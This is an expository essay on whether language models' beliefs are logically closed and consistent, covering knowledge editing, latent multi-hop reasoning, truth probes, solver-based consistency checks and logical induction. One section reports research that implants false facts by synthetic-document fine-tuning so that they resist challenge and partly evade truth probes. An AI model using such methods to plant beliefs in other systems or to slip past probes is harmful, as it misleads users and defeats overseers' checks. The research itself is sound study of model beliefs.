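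In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported a failure on a much simpler consequence, which they called the reversal curse. They fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. On Hintikka's model of belief, the two directions express a single proposition, so nobody could believe one without the other. Models could reverse such a sentence when it appeared in their prompt, so the failure was in what they had learned from training.

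Roi Cohen and colleagues released a broader test, RippleEdits, in the same year. It changes one fact in a model and then tests the model on related facts. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) describes the test's categories. "Logical generalisation" covers facts that change because of the relation itself. For example, someone who gains a brother also gains a sibling. Composition questions combine the edited fact with another one, so a model that has learned that Keir Starmer is the British prime minister should be able to say when the prime minister was born. Other questions use a different name for the same subject, or ask about facts that should not have changed. Dong and colleagues put the accuracy of existing editing methods on logical generalisation at around 20%.

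The way these methods work makes this result unsurprising. Many descend from the experiment that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. As Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, explain, they treat part of a layer as a table W that turns one list of numbers into another:

Wk = v

Here k represents a subject, such as the browser Chrome, and v carries information about it, such as that Google developed it. To make the model answer "Apple" instead, the engineer finds a new list v* that produces this answer and computes a change Δ to the weights so that

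(W + Δ)k ≈ v*

The equation does not specify where Chrome's developer has its headquarters, so the model's answer to that question changes only if the model works it out from the altered information.

Edits can also damage beliefs that should not have changed. Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, using a strong method called AlphaEdit. The model gave the new answers 97% of the time but kept only 31% of the other facts they tested. With their own method, it kept 74%.

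Hase and colleagues returned to the subject in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) with a standard that allows for uncertainty. Many beliefs support others only to a degree. For example, if 90% of the Oslo-born people in a dataset speak Norwegian, a model that learns only that someone was born in Oslo should give a probability of about 0.9 that the person speaks Norwegian. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same data as a language model to calculate the exact probability each related belief should have after an edit. The edited language models generalised poorly to those beliefs and became inconsistent. They also suggested that current models may not always have editable beliefs.

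### Editing the consequences too

Scores for logical generalisation have since risen considerably, mainly because newer methods also edit the consequences. Dong and colleagues extract rules from the database Wikidata, such as "the first lady is the president's wife", and keep those that the language model accepts as generally true. When someone edits a fact, their method uses these rules to find which other facts should change, queries the model for any missing details, and edits those facts as well.

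Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce a method called JNO in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. It plans the changes to related facts together, limits the disturbance to facts that should stay the same, and declines an edit that looks likely to fail. They gave every method in their comparison the same related facts to edit. The results below are for Llama 3 8B on RippleEdits. MEMIT is a method that can edit many facts at once, and LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute.

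| Method | Tested by | Logical generalisation | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Dong and colleagues | 18.6% | 34.3% |
| MEMIT, consequences edited too | Dong and colleagues | 58.7% | 37.4% |
| LoRA | Dong and colleagues | 23.7% | 41.7% |
| LoRA, consequences edited too | Dong and colleagues | 65.7% | 51.0% |
| MEMIT, related facts edited too | Huang and colleagues | 58.3% | 38.9% |
| JNO, related facts edited too | Huang and colleagues | 72.1% | 58.2% |

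Editing the consequences raised MEMIT's score for logical generalisation by 40 percentage points, but its score for composition by only 3. This suggests that the model mostly learned the extra facts it was given and got little better at drawing conclusions from an edit. The model resembles Abe more than Bob. If the president changes again, someone has to run the software again, or the model will still treat the previous first lady as the current one.

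Many RippleEdits questions also require no inference. Liu and colleagues found that the edited sentence contained the answer to 1,373 of the 2,959 questions about whether an edit had spread. Further training on the edited sentences raised a small Llama model's accuracy on these questions from 12% to 76%, but its accuracy on the other questions fell from 9% to 8%.

Liu and colleagues train a second network to adjust each weight update so that the edited model can answer questions about the consequences. Their method reached 22% on questions whose answers were not in the edit. The original model scored the same when they put the new fact in the prompt, so the edit was not the only obstacle. The model often lacked the other fact it needed, such as who Starmer's siblings are. They therefore built a second test around well-known things. For example, they introduce an invented man who was born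 in the United States and ask for the currency of the country where he was born. Their method scored 64% when its training had covered the same things and relations, but 18% when both were new.

### Implanting a fact through documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested much more distant consequences, using false facts such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A language model turned this into about 40,000 news articles, textbooks and other documents. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method, synthetic document fine-tuning, with AlphaEdit and with the most effective of 20 prompts that asserted the fact.

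They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, at four levels of plausibility. Some were about events after the model's training data ended. Others were false but conceivable news stories, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Subtle falsehoods included the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible facts, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

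To see how widely each belief affected the model's answers, the researchers gave it practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked about direct consequences, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries, and about rough estimates of quantities that the fact would affect, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their working temperature. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded unclear answers.

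Facts introduced through either the documents or the prompts affected all three kinds of answer, though the least plausible facts had less effect in the practical tasks. The false law of gravity even affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one part or consequence of a fact without the rest.

It is less clear how much of this the model derived. The description of each invented world included some implications of the fact, so the documents may have stated many of the consequences outright. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a major reason the facts spread so well. A stricter test would remove every mention of a consequence from the documents before asking about it. But the descriptions also specify which other beliefs should change, which logic alone cannot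 determine. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, the year may have a different length, or some other mechanism may keep it the same.

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the beliefs in three ways. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the implanted fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often stopped treating the fact as true, and edits made with AlphaEdit also failed. Models trained on documents usually continued to treat it as true, except for some of the least plausible facts. Letting a similarly trained Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens made little difference.

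A model can keep an implanted fact under pressure and still have inconsistent beliefs. The opposing model pointed out contradictions that the fact caused. An AGM believer could keep the fact by giving up whatever conflicted with it, but a model that kept both would be inconsistent, and the debate scores don't show which happened. At least one model was inconsistent, because it used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Lewis's fragments would describe this well.

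Slocum and colleagues also trained a truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. After document training or prompting, the probe usually classified the implanted statement as true and the statement it replaced as false, except for the least plausible facts. A revised belief should produce this result. But the prompted models later abandoned the same facts under pressure, so in their case the probe probably detected a current judgement that depended on the prompt.

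In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 and tested them on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training and three of the five conceivable news stories. The model may believe even the falsehoods that the probes detected. The synthetic documents used more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of that wording.

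### Two steps without writing

A model may recall a consequence it has stored, derive it within a single forward pass (one run through its layers), or write out intermediate steps and read them back before it answers. Researchers study single-pass derivation with two-step questions that the model must answer immediately.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Mikita Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so that the combined answers could not have appeared in earlier training data. Without writing out intermediate steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one learned before fine-tuning. A model may therefore be able to combine an edited fact with older facts but not with another edited fact.

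Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a cause in a small eight-layer network. They trained it on artificial facts, only some of which also appeared in two-step examples. The network learned to answer new two-step questions only if the second fact had appeared in such examples. Otherwise, accuracy stayed near chance, although the network had learned both facts.

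For the question about Oslo, the lower layers correctly worked out "Norway" by the fifth layer, and the upper layers then had to use "Norway" to find "Europe". But when the network learned "Norway is in Europe" as a separate fact, the lower layers had already found "Europe" and the upper layers only had to pass it on, so the upper layers never learned to look up that fact. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper and lower layers share weights and ran the input through them twice, the network could answer every type of two-step question. If large models have the same weakness, training one on a corrected fact about Norway might correct its answers to direct questions about Norway but not to questions that reach Norway through Oslo.

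Larger models have become much better at combining facts from ordinary training without writing out their reasoning. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tested this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, using questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. He chose questions that would be hard to answer by guessing or by recalling a memorized answer.

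| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four steps. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain because its reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt therefore counted answers with visible reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected. The scores for Gemini and Opus come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without the added numbers, Gemini got 46% on two steps and 18% on three. The numbers contain no reasoning, but they give the model more positions at which to compute, so the distinction between a single pass and written reasoning is not entirely clear.

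Much smaller models struggle even when the prompt supplies every fact. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt gives three people's birth years, says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them, and asks for the birth year of one of those other people. Guessing would be right a third of the time. After training on a trillion tokens, only transformers with 8 billion weights reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of other text removed most of that advantage. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-step questions perfectly when Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem.

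Training models to reason in internal steps can also help. With the method in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), models answered two-step questions almost as accurately as with written reasoning, and more efficiently.

### Which kind of consequence closure should require

Closure requires a network to believe the consequences of its beliefs, whether it stores them separately or derives them. A network that had stored every consequence on a finite list would therefore pass a test on that list, at least until someone changed one of its beliefs. AGM also requires the belief set to be closed after each change. Stored consequences can meet that requirement only if someone finds and updates all those affected by the change, whereas derived ones should change without further work.

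A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only so many steps in a single pass, and it would be unreasonable to require it to derive every consequence of its beliefs in that pass. People have limits too. Joe is not irrational if he needs a pencil to work out that thirteen dozen eggs make 156, but he does not believe that there are 156 until he has done the sum. A model that can reach a conclusion only by writing out the steps is in much the same position. Its written reasoning shows what it can infer from its beliefs, but does not show that those beliefs were already logically closed.

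The right requirement for the engineer's warehouse model depends on whether the model writes out its reasoning before it chooses a shelf. If it always does, it may be enough for the model to reliably recall that acetone is flammable and apply the rule about the furnace. If it chooses a shelf immediately, it needs to have stored the conclusion or be able to derive it in a single pass. The same requirement applies when an inspector relies on a probe that reads the activations before the model has written anything.

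She can test whether the model derives the consequence or has it stored by changing the rule to allow flammable goods next to the furnace, without mentioning acetone, and then asking where acetone may go, with and without written reasoning. If both answers change, the model probably derives the consequence in a single pass. If only the reasoned answer changes, the immediate one probably comes from a stored copy, and the two answers now contradict each other. If neither changes, the edit may have altered the model's statements about the rule without altering the belief it uses.

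## What a static check would have to do

To test whether her warehouse model derives a consequence, the engineer can change a rule and ask where acetone may go, but she has to think of acetone first. She would rather have a program that checks the model's beliefs before the warehouse opens and lists every contradiction and missing consequence.

Programmers have tools of this kind for ordinary software. In *Static Program Analysis*, Møller and Schwartzbach describe static analysis as reasoning about a program's behaviour without running it. They contrast it with testing, which can reveal errors but can't show that there are none. Suppose a program divides by x − 7. A tester might try a thousand values of x and miss 7. A static analyser works out from the code which values x could have at the division, and gives a warning if 7 may be among them.

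Theorems by Alan Turing and Henry Rice imply that no analyser can answer such questions correctly for every program, so analysers approximate. A cautious analyser warns whenever it can't rule out the kind of error it checks for. Some of its warnings are false, but a program that gets none is free of that kind of error.

### From programs to frozen networks

A static check tests the beliefs of a frozen network, one whose weights no longer change, by inspecting the weights or a list of beliefs read from them, without waiting for a failure in use. The word "static" is slightly loose, because nobody can yet read propositions directly from the weights. In practice, the checker has to run the network on sentences and record its activations or answers. The checker does this before anyone relies on the network, chooses sentences that cover a subject, and tests whether the verdicts fit together logically.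 A user sees only the beliefs that happen to come up, and notices a contradiction only if all the conflicting beliefs come up.

A single pass through a network over an input of limited length always finishes, so Rice's theorem does not rule out checking it. One could in principle try every input, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different inputs of just 20 tokens, which is too many to try.

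Researchers in neural network verification prove properties of a whole region of inputs at once instead of testing every input. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues did this for small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, proving that a network's output stayed within stated bounds for all distances, speeds and angles within given ranges. This works because numbers describe the region exactly. No such range of numbers includes every way of saying that Oslo is in Norway while excluding everything else. The property to prove would also have to relate the network's verdicts on several sentences, whereas a bound limits its output over one region.

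A static check of beliefs would therefore need other steps:

1. List the propositions to check.
2. Read the network's verdict on each one.
3. Write down how the propositions are logically related.
4. Run a program that looks for contradictions and missing consequences.
5. Decide what each reported conflict means.

### Listing the propositions

Chalmers proposes a "thought logging" system that would take a full description of an AI system's computation and produce a running list of its attitudes. His short example log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

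The log can't be complete if believing p brings with it a belief in "p or q" for every q. Even a small vocabulary is too large to cover. From n independent propositions, one can use "and", "or" and "not" to build

2^(2ⁿ)

propositions that differ in meaning. Three propositions yield 256, and five yield more than four billion. A checker can leave most of these out, because a program can derive "p or q" from p whenever somebody needs it. Of the ways Chalmers suggests to shorten the log, searching it for attitudes that meet some criterion would suit the engineer best. She could ask for everything the model accepts about flammable goods. A log of active judgements alone would tell her less, since she wants to know what the model will believe about goods that it isn't currently processing.

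A harder problem is that the network may have beliefs that nobody would think to list. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of networks that solve problems in unfamiliar ways. Some image classifiers recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small network learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, with a Fourier transform, a method its investigators understood only afterwards. If the warehouse model sorts goods by some category that has no name in English, its beliefs about "flammable" goods might be perfectly consistent and have little effect on where it puts them. Chalmers accepts that a log may need new notation for propositions that our language can't express.

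He also suggests logging reasons by linking each attitude to the others it supports. These links would distinguish Abe from Bob, who had the same beliefs about the steel subsidy but revised them differently.

### Reading the verdicts

A probe that works on one part of the list may fail on another. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes for simple statements about cities were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but up to about layer 10 they classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. A checker who chose the layer by its accuracy on simple statements could easily choose one where the probe fails on negated statements.

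The prompt also affected which truth direction a probe found. Poulis and colleagues trained some probes on bare statements and others on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two resulting directions were almost unrelated. A probe trained on simpler statements can also fail on harder ones. One test used statements of the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on such statements had an AUC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, which is close to guessing. The model evidently had some information about the longer lists that the second probe did not detect. A useful list for a static check would mix facts, negations and rules, so accuracy on simple facts will probably overstate the probe's accuracy on the whole list.

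Probes make mistakes even on easy material. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that classified clear truths and falsehoods from Llama-3-8B's activations with 94% accuracy. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe meant to detect false premises in questions put to Minerva-7B wrongly flagged 5 of 20 questions whose premises were true.

### How many alarms would be false

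A modest error rate does a lot of damage when a check combines several readings. Take a network that accepts A, accepts "if A then B", and accepts B. Its beliefs are in order. Suppose the probe errs on each proposition 5% of the time, independently. The three readings look contradictory only if the probe is right about A and the conditional but wrong about B, which has a probability of

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.045

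So about 4.5% of sound triples will look contradictory. The probe gets at least one reading wrong in about 14% of triples, but most of these errors don't produce a contradiction. For example, if the probe wrongly shows that the network rejects A, the readings are still consistent.

How much the false alarms matter depends on how many real contradictions there are. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 triples are real contradictions, in which the network accepts A and the conditional but rejects B. The probe detects one of these only if it reads all three propositions correctly.

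| Probe's error rate | False alarms | Real contradictions found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | 997 |
| 1% | 970 | 970 |
| 5% | 4,467 | 857 |
| 6% | 5,249 | 831 |

With an error rate of 5%, only about one alarm in six is real. The even split at 1% is no accident. If e is the error rate and r is the share of triples that are really contradictory, real alarms outnumber false ones when

r(1 − e)³ > (1 − r)(1 − e)²e

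which simplifies to r > e. To be worth following up, then, a check needs a probe that errs less often than the network contradicts itself. As networks become more consistent, this gets harder to achieve.

Reading each proposition three times and taking the majority result would cut a 5% error rate to about 0.7% if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since a probe that misreads a sentence because of its subject or grammar is likely to misread it again. A single error can also produce many apparent contradictions. If the probe wrongly reports that the network rejects "Norway has a coast", this will appear to conflict with the network's beliefs about every Norwegian port. Such a cluster of conflicts is easy to recognise because one misreading explains them all.

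### What a linear read-out can miss

The simplest probes are linear, so their score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Quigley (2026), in *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, proves when such a score can be exactly 1 for true and 0 for false. One of his examples has four people and two properties, writing and being published. One person has both, one only writes, one is published without writing (perhaps thanks to a ghostwriter), and one has neither.

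Suppose the network represents each person by two numbers, x for writing and y for being published:

| | x | y | Writes | Does not write | Writes and is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The number x is an exact read-out of "writes", and 1 − x is an exact read-out of "does not write". A linear read-out of "writes and is published" would have the form ax + by + c. Its score must be 0 for person 4, so c = 0. It must also be 0 for persons 2 and 3, so a = 0 and b = 0. But this gives person 1 a score of 0 instead of 1, so no exact linear read-out exists.

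A probe can still classify everyone correctly by using a threshold, because only person 1 has x + y above 1.5. But the sum itself is not a truth value or a probability, and a checker who treated it as one would make mistakes. For some combinations, such as "has exactly one of the two properties", even a threshold fails. Persons 2 and 3 would both have to score above the threshold and persons 1 and 4 below it, but for any linear score, persons 2 and 3 together have the same total as persons 1 and 4.

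Quigley also tested GloVe and word2vec, two older systems that represent each word by a list of numbers. Thresholds could separate most of the properties he tried, but none had an exact linear read-out. A language model's layers aren't linear, so it can compute a conjunction and represent the result along a separate direction. Bao and colleagues did find that probes trained on single statements generalized to statements joined by "and". The mathematics shows only that success on the parts and their negations doesn't guarantee success on the combination.

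A checker can avoid this problem by reading the parts separately and combining them outside the network. Quigley proves that the result is exact if the separate readings are. But it doesn't show whether the network has combined the parts itself. To find out whether the warehouse model has drawn the conclusion about acetone, the engineer still has to read its verdict on that conclusion.

### Supplying the relations and running a solver

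A solver is a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes the two ways to use one to test beliefs. The beliefs are consistent if the solver finds a way to make them all true, and they entail a conclusion if the solver proves that adding the conclusion's negation makes them contradictory.

For the warehouse, the beliefs might be:

flammable(acetone)

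flammable(acetone) → not near_furnace(acetone)

The solver finds these beliefs consistent. When the engineer adds near_furnace(acetone), it finds a contradiction, so the beliefs entail that acetone may not go near the furnace. If this conclusion is not among the model's beliefs, she has found a missing consequence. Adding the conclusion itself and finding no contradiction would not have shown that it follows, because the beliefs are also compatible with "the furnace is green", which they don't entail.

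The engineer should look for contradictions before looking for missing consequences. Inconsistent beliefs entail every proposition, so the solver would report every proposition the model rejects as a missing consequence.

The solver treats "Oslo is in Norway" as a meaningless symbol, so someone must supply the rule about containment. The checker could use true rules, but then a conflict may show only that the network lacks one of them. It could instead use only rules that the network accepts, but this requires probing the network for each rule, which may be harder than probing for simple facts.

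A static check also requires translating sentences into formulas. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) used language models for this in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*. They wrote 390 case files on topics such as scheduling and building access, each with about five related questions. For each question, a model classified a statement as following from the file, contradicting it, or doing neither. The model then translated its answers into formulas for a solver to check against the file.

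When five models answered each question separately, they got 74% to 80% of the answers right, but only 46% to 56% of their sets of answers were jointly consistent with the file. Letting them write out their reasoning raised this only to between 50% and 60%. For each conflict, the solver also identified an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the answers that cannot all be true given the file, which narrows down where a checker has to look.

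Of the translations that Salla and colleagues examined by hand, 91% to 95% were correct. Some of the faulty ones left out a step or added a variable that didn't belong, and one got a negation wrong. In their system such failures led to an answer of "unknown". That is a safe way to fail, but "unknown" never contradicts anything, so a model can pass a consistency check by reaching no conclusions. Only a check for missing consequences would catch this. The prompt also supplied all the premises, so the results concern current judgements. A check of stored beliefs would have to obtain the premises from the network as well.

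### Deciding what a conflict means

Suppose the solver reports that a network accepts that Oslo is in Norway and that Norway is in Europe, but denies that Oslo is in Europe. The network may have contradictory beliefs, but there are several other explanations, and the checker can test for each.

| Possible explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The probe misread a verdict | Use a probe trained on different sentences |
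| The translation changed the meaning | Compare the sentence with the formula by hand |
| The network lacks the rule about containment | Read its verdict on the rule |
| The verdicts came from different contexts | Repeat all the readings in one context |
| The network doesn't use what the probe reads | Change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes |
| Each belief is probable but they are not all likely to be true | Read probabilities and compute the incoherence score |

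The advice about contexts follows Andrews, who recommends giving the model a single role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that its probabilities should agree across roles. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations rather than causes, so a probe may read something the network doesn't use. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, for example, the probe on Minerva-7B picked up a real signal, telling true premises from false ones 77% of the time, but it had not found what made the model produce the false answers.

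The last explanation matters most for large cores, because a solver treats every accepted proposition as certain and so would flag the beliefs of the author in the preface paradox as inconsistent.

### How hard the logic is

Even with perfect readings and translations, the solver may need too long. Computer scientists have settled how hard each kind of check is in the worst case:

| Question | Difficulty in general |
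|---|---|
| Are these beliefs consistent in propositional logic? | NP-complete |
| Do they entail q in propositional logic? | coNP-complete |
| Do they entail q in first-order logic? | Undecidable |
| Are these probabilities coherent? | NP-complete |

Propositional logic deals with whole propositions joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". A set of beliefs in this form is consistent if some assignment of true and false to the basic propositions makes every belief true. Anyone can check a proposed assignment quickly, which puts the problem of deciding whether one exists in the class NP, but finding one may take far longer. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that this decision problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and as hard as any other problem there, and nobody has found a method that is fast in every case.

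For entailment, the negative answer is the one with a short proof. A single assignment that makes the premises true and the conclusion false shows that the conclusion does not follow. When the conclusion does follow, nobody knows how to give a short proof in every case.

Christopher Cherniak, in *Minimal Rationality*, worked out how long it would take to test beliefs for consistency with a truth table, which has a line for each way of assigning true and false. He imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton and has been running for 20 billion years, then the estimated age of the universe. It still could not finish the table for 138 independent propositions. The table has

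2¹³⁸ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁴¹

lines. At about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds each, they would take some 37 billion years. With 137 propositions the computer would finish just in time.

This estimate is for the most laborious method, and modern solvers are much more efficient. When a solver finds that a few assignments already lead to a contradiction, it skips every line that contains them. Solvers routinely solve industrial problems with far more than 138 variables, although they fail on some much smaller ones. Salla and colleagues limited their solver to 30 seconds, and it occasionally ran out of time on complicated cases.

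How hard the check is also depends on the form of the beliefs. Checking facts about places is easy when the only rules are that certain facts together imply another, or that certain facts can't all be true. A program can start from the listed facts, apply the containment rule to every linked pair, and repeat until it finds nothing new. With 1,000 places there are at most a million containment facts to find, so it soon stops. It can then look for cities in two continents. Checking is hard mostly when beliefs contain "or", because the program may double its work each time it has to consider two cases separately, such as Kate being married and Kate being unmarried.

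First-order logic adds "every" and "some". Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows in this logic. A checker that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find a contradiction if one follows, but otherwise it may search forever. For a finite list of places or goods, the checker can avoid an endless search by replacing each general rule with all its instances, as Salla and colleagues did for rules about access. The resulting problem is propositional again, though it may be very large.

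For probabilities, Andrews describes a linear program that finds the best Dutch book quickly relative to the number of possible worlds. In his and Sarkar's test on stock returns, the four ranges gave only four worlds. But 20 independent propositions give over a million worlds, and 138 give as many as there are lines in Cherniak's truth table. Checking coherence is still in NP, because if n probabilities fit some distribution over worlds, they also fit one that uses at most n + 1 worlds. Given such a distribution, a checker only has to do the sums.

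### Checking small groups

Dragonevskiy points out that if we fix the size of the groups we check, the work grows only moderately with the length of the list. A list of 1,000 propositions contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, which a computer can manage. It also contains about 41 billion groups of four, so it helps to check only groups that fit some pattern, such as a conjunction with its two parts.

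A set can pass all the small checks and fail as a whole. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cem each voted yes or no, and a network gives a probability of 0.9 to each of these claims:

- Ann and Ben voted differently.
- Ben and Cem voted differently.
- Ann and Cem voted differently.

Any two of these claims could be true together, and every pair of probabilities is coherent. But with only two ways to vote, at least two of the three people must have voted the same way, so at most two of the claims can be true. Coherent probabilities for the three claims would therefore add up to at most 2, but these add up to 2.7. A bettor who stakes the same amount against each claim can guarantee a profit of 0.7/3, or about 0.23, per unit staked.

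Checking triples would reveal this, but it would miss some larger inconsistencies. Suppose 101 people sitting in a circle each vote yes or no, and we claim of each person that they voted differently from the next. Any 100 of these claims could be true together, but all 101 could not, because the votes would have to alternate around a circle with an odd number of seats. Whatever group size we check, some inconsistent set of claims will pass.

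Asking more questions can help the checker find such a contradiction. Suppose it also asks whether the first voter agreed with the third, the fourth, and so on up to the hundredth. If the network gives a definite answer each time, at least one triple of its answers must be contradictory. If every triple were consistent, the answers would imply, step by step, that the first and last voters agreed, which the network has already denied. This takes only 98 extra questions, but the checker has to know which ones to ask, and the contradiction may still go undetected if the network answers "unknown" to some of them.

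Checking larger groups or adding questions can raise the incoherence score but never lower it. If the readings are right, a positive score from small groups therefore proves that the network is incoherent, but a score of zero does not rule out incoherence in what was left unchecked. A conservative program analyser works the other way around, since it may give false warnings but gives none only when the program is free of the errors it checks for.

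### Logical induction

If no practical reasoner can be fully coherent, we might want a standard that a reasoner could meet before it has worked everything out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposes one.

"Logical Induction" describes a market in mathematical sentences that opens every day. A ticket for a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence turns out to be true, and the day's price is the market's probability that it is true. A program slowly proves theorems, which settle more and more of the tickets. The traders are strategies that a computer can carry out in a reasonable time. The market is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

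This forces the market's prices to reflect patterns before anyone has proved them. Suppose the market opens a new ticket each day on whether a certain distant digit of π is a 7. If the price were always 50 cents, a trader could keep selling tickets and make unlimited profits as the program worked out the digits. So if no efficient trader can find a better pattern in the digits, the price has to settle near 10 cents long before the program reaches them.

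Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard, though the one they describe is far too slow for practical use. They also proved that its prices become coherent in the limit, but the prices on any particular day may be incoherent. The market may charge 60 cents each for a sentence and its negation, as long as no trader can keep profiting from such mistakes forever.

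The standard therefore applies to a process of learning, and a static check can't test for it. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a market meets the standard, so one day's prices can't show whether it does. A frozen network also doesn't correct its prices. If it gives 0.6 to both a sentence and its negation today, it will do the same tomorrow when asked in the same way, and the same bettor can profit again.

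### Löb's theorem

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows a problem with relying on a network to vouch for its own beliefs so that nobody has to list them. The theorem applies to a system whose beliefs are closed under logic and which can describe and verify its own proofs, as standard theories of arithmetic can.

Write □p for "the system proves p". To affirm its own soundness about p, the system would have to prove □p → p, which means that if it proves p, then p is true. Löb showed that it can prove this only if it proves p itself. The proof uses a sentence L that says, in effect, "if the system proves L, then p":

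1. Suppose the system proves L. Then it proves □L → p, because that is what L says. It can also verify its proof of L, so it proves □L. Combining these, it proves p.
2. The system can follow the reasoning in step 1, so it proves □L → □p.
3. By assumption, it proves □p → p. So it proves □L → p.
4. But □L → p is what L says, so the system has proved L.
5. It can verify this proof, so it proves □L. With step 3, it proves p.

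A system that proved its own soundness for every proposition would therefore prove every proposition, including 0 = 1. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. It can't even prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. An inconsistent system can, because it can prove anything.

Raymond Smullyan's *Forever Undecided* (1987) restates such results in terms of belief, but they apply only to believers who draw all the consequences of their beliefs. Language models don't, so a model that says all its beliefs are true need not believe that 0 = 1, but its statement is weak evidence that they are true. A model could more sensibly claim that 99% of its answers are correct, as a careful author might say of the statements in a book.

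The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone else from checking a finite list. If a solver finds a way to make all 200 propositions on the engineer's list true at once, the list is consistent, regardless of the model's own assessment.

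## Training or building networks to be consistent

When a check finds a contradiction, an engineer can correct the network's answers from outside, retrain the network, or build one whose design rules the contradiction out. These options cover different propositions, and some leave the network's beliefs unchanged.

### Correcting the answers from outside

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked a question-answering model yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, and stored each answer with the model's confidence in it. They also gave a solver 2,612 rules, such as that dogs have tails and that nothing is both a bird and a fish. The solver labeled each stored statement true or false, looking for the labels with the smallest total penalty. Each answer it changed added a penalty, which was larger if the model had been more confident in that answer, and so did each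 rule that the labels still broke.

In one case the model accepted that a pine is a tree, a plant and a vertebrate. Suppose its confidence was 0.9 for "tree", 0.6 for "plant" and 0.7 for "vertebrate". Suppose also that there is a penalty of 1 for breaking the rule that trees are plants, and the same penalty for breaking the rule that no plant is a vertebrate.

| Change | Cost of changed answers | Cost of broken rules | Total |
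|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reject "vertebrate" | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Reject "plant" | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Reject "plant" and "tree" | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The solver rejects "vertebrate", although with these numbers the model was less sure of "plant", because giving up "plant" would cause trouble with "tree".

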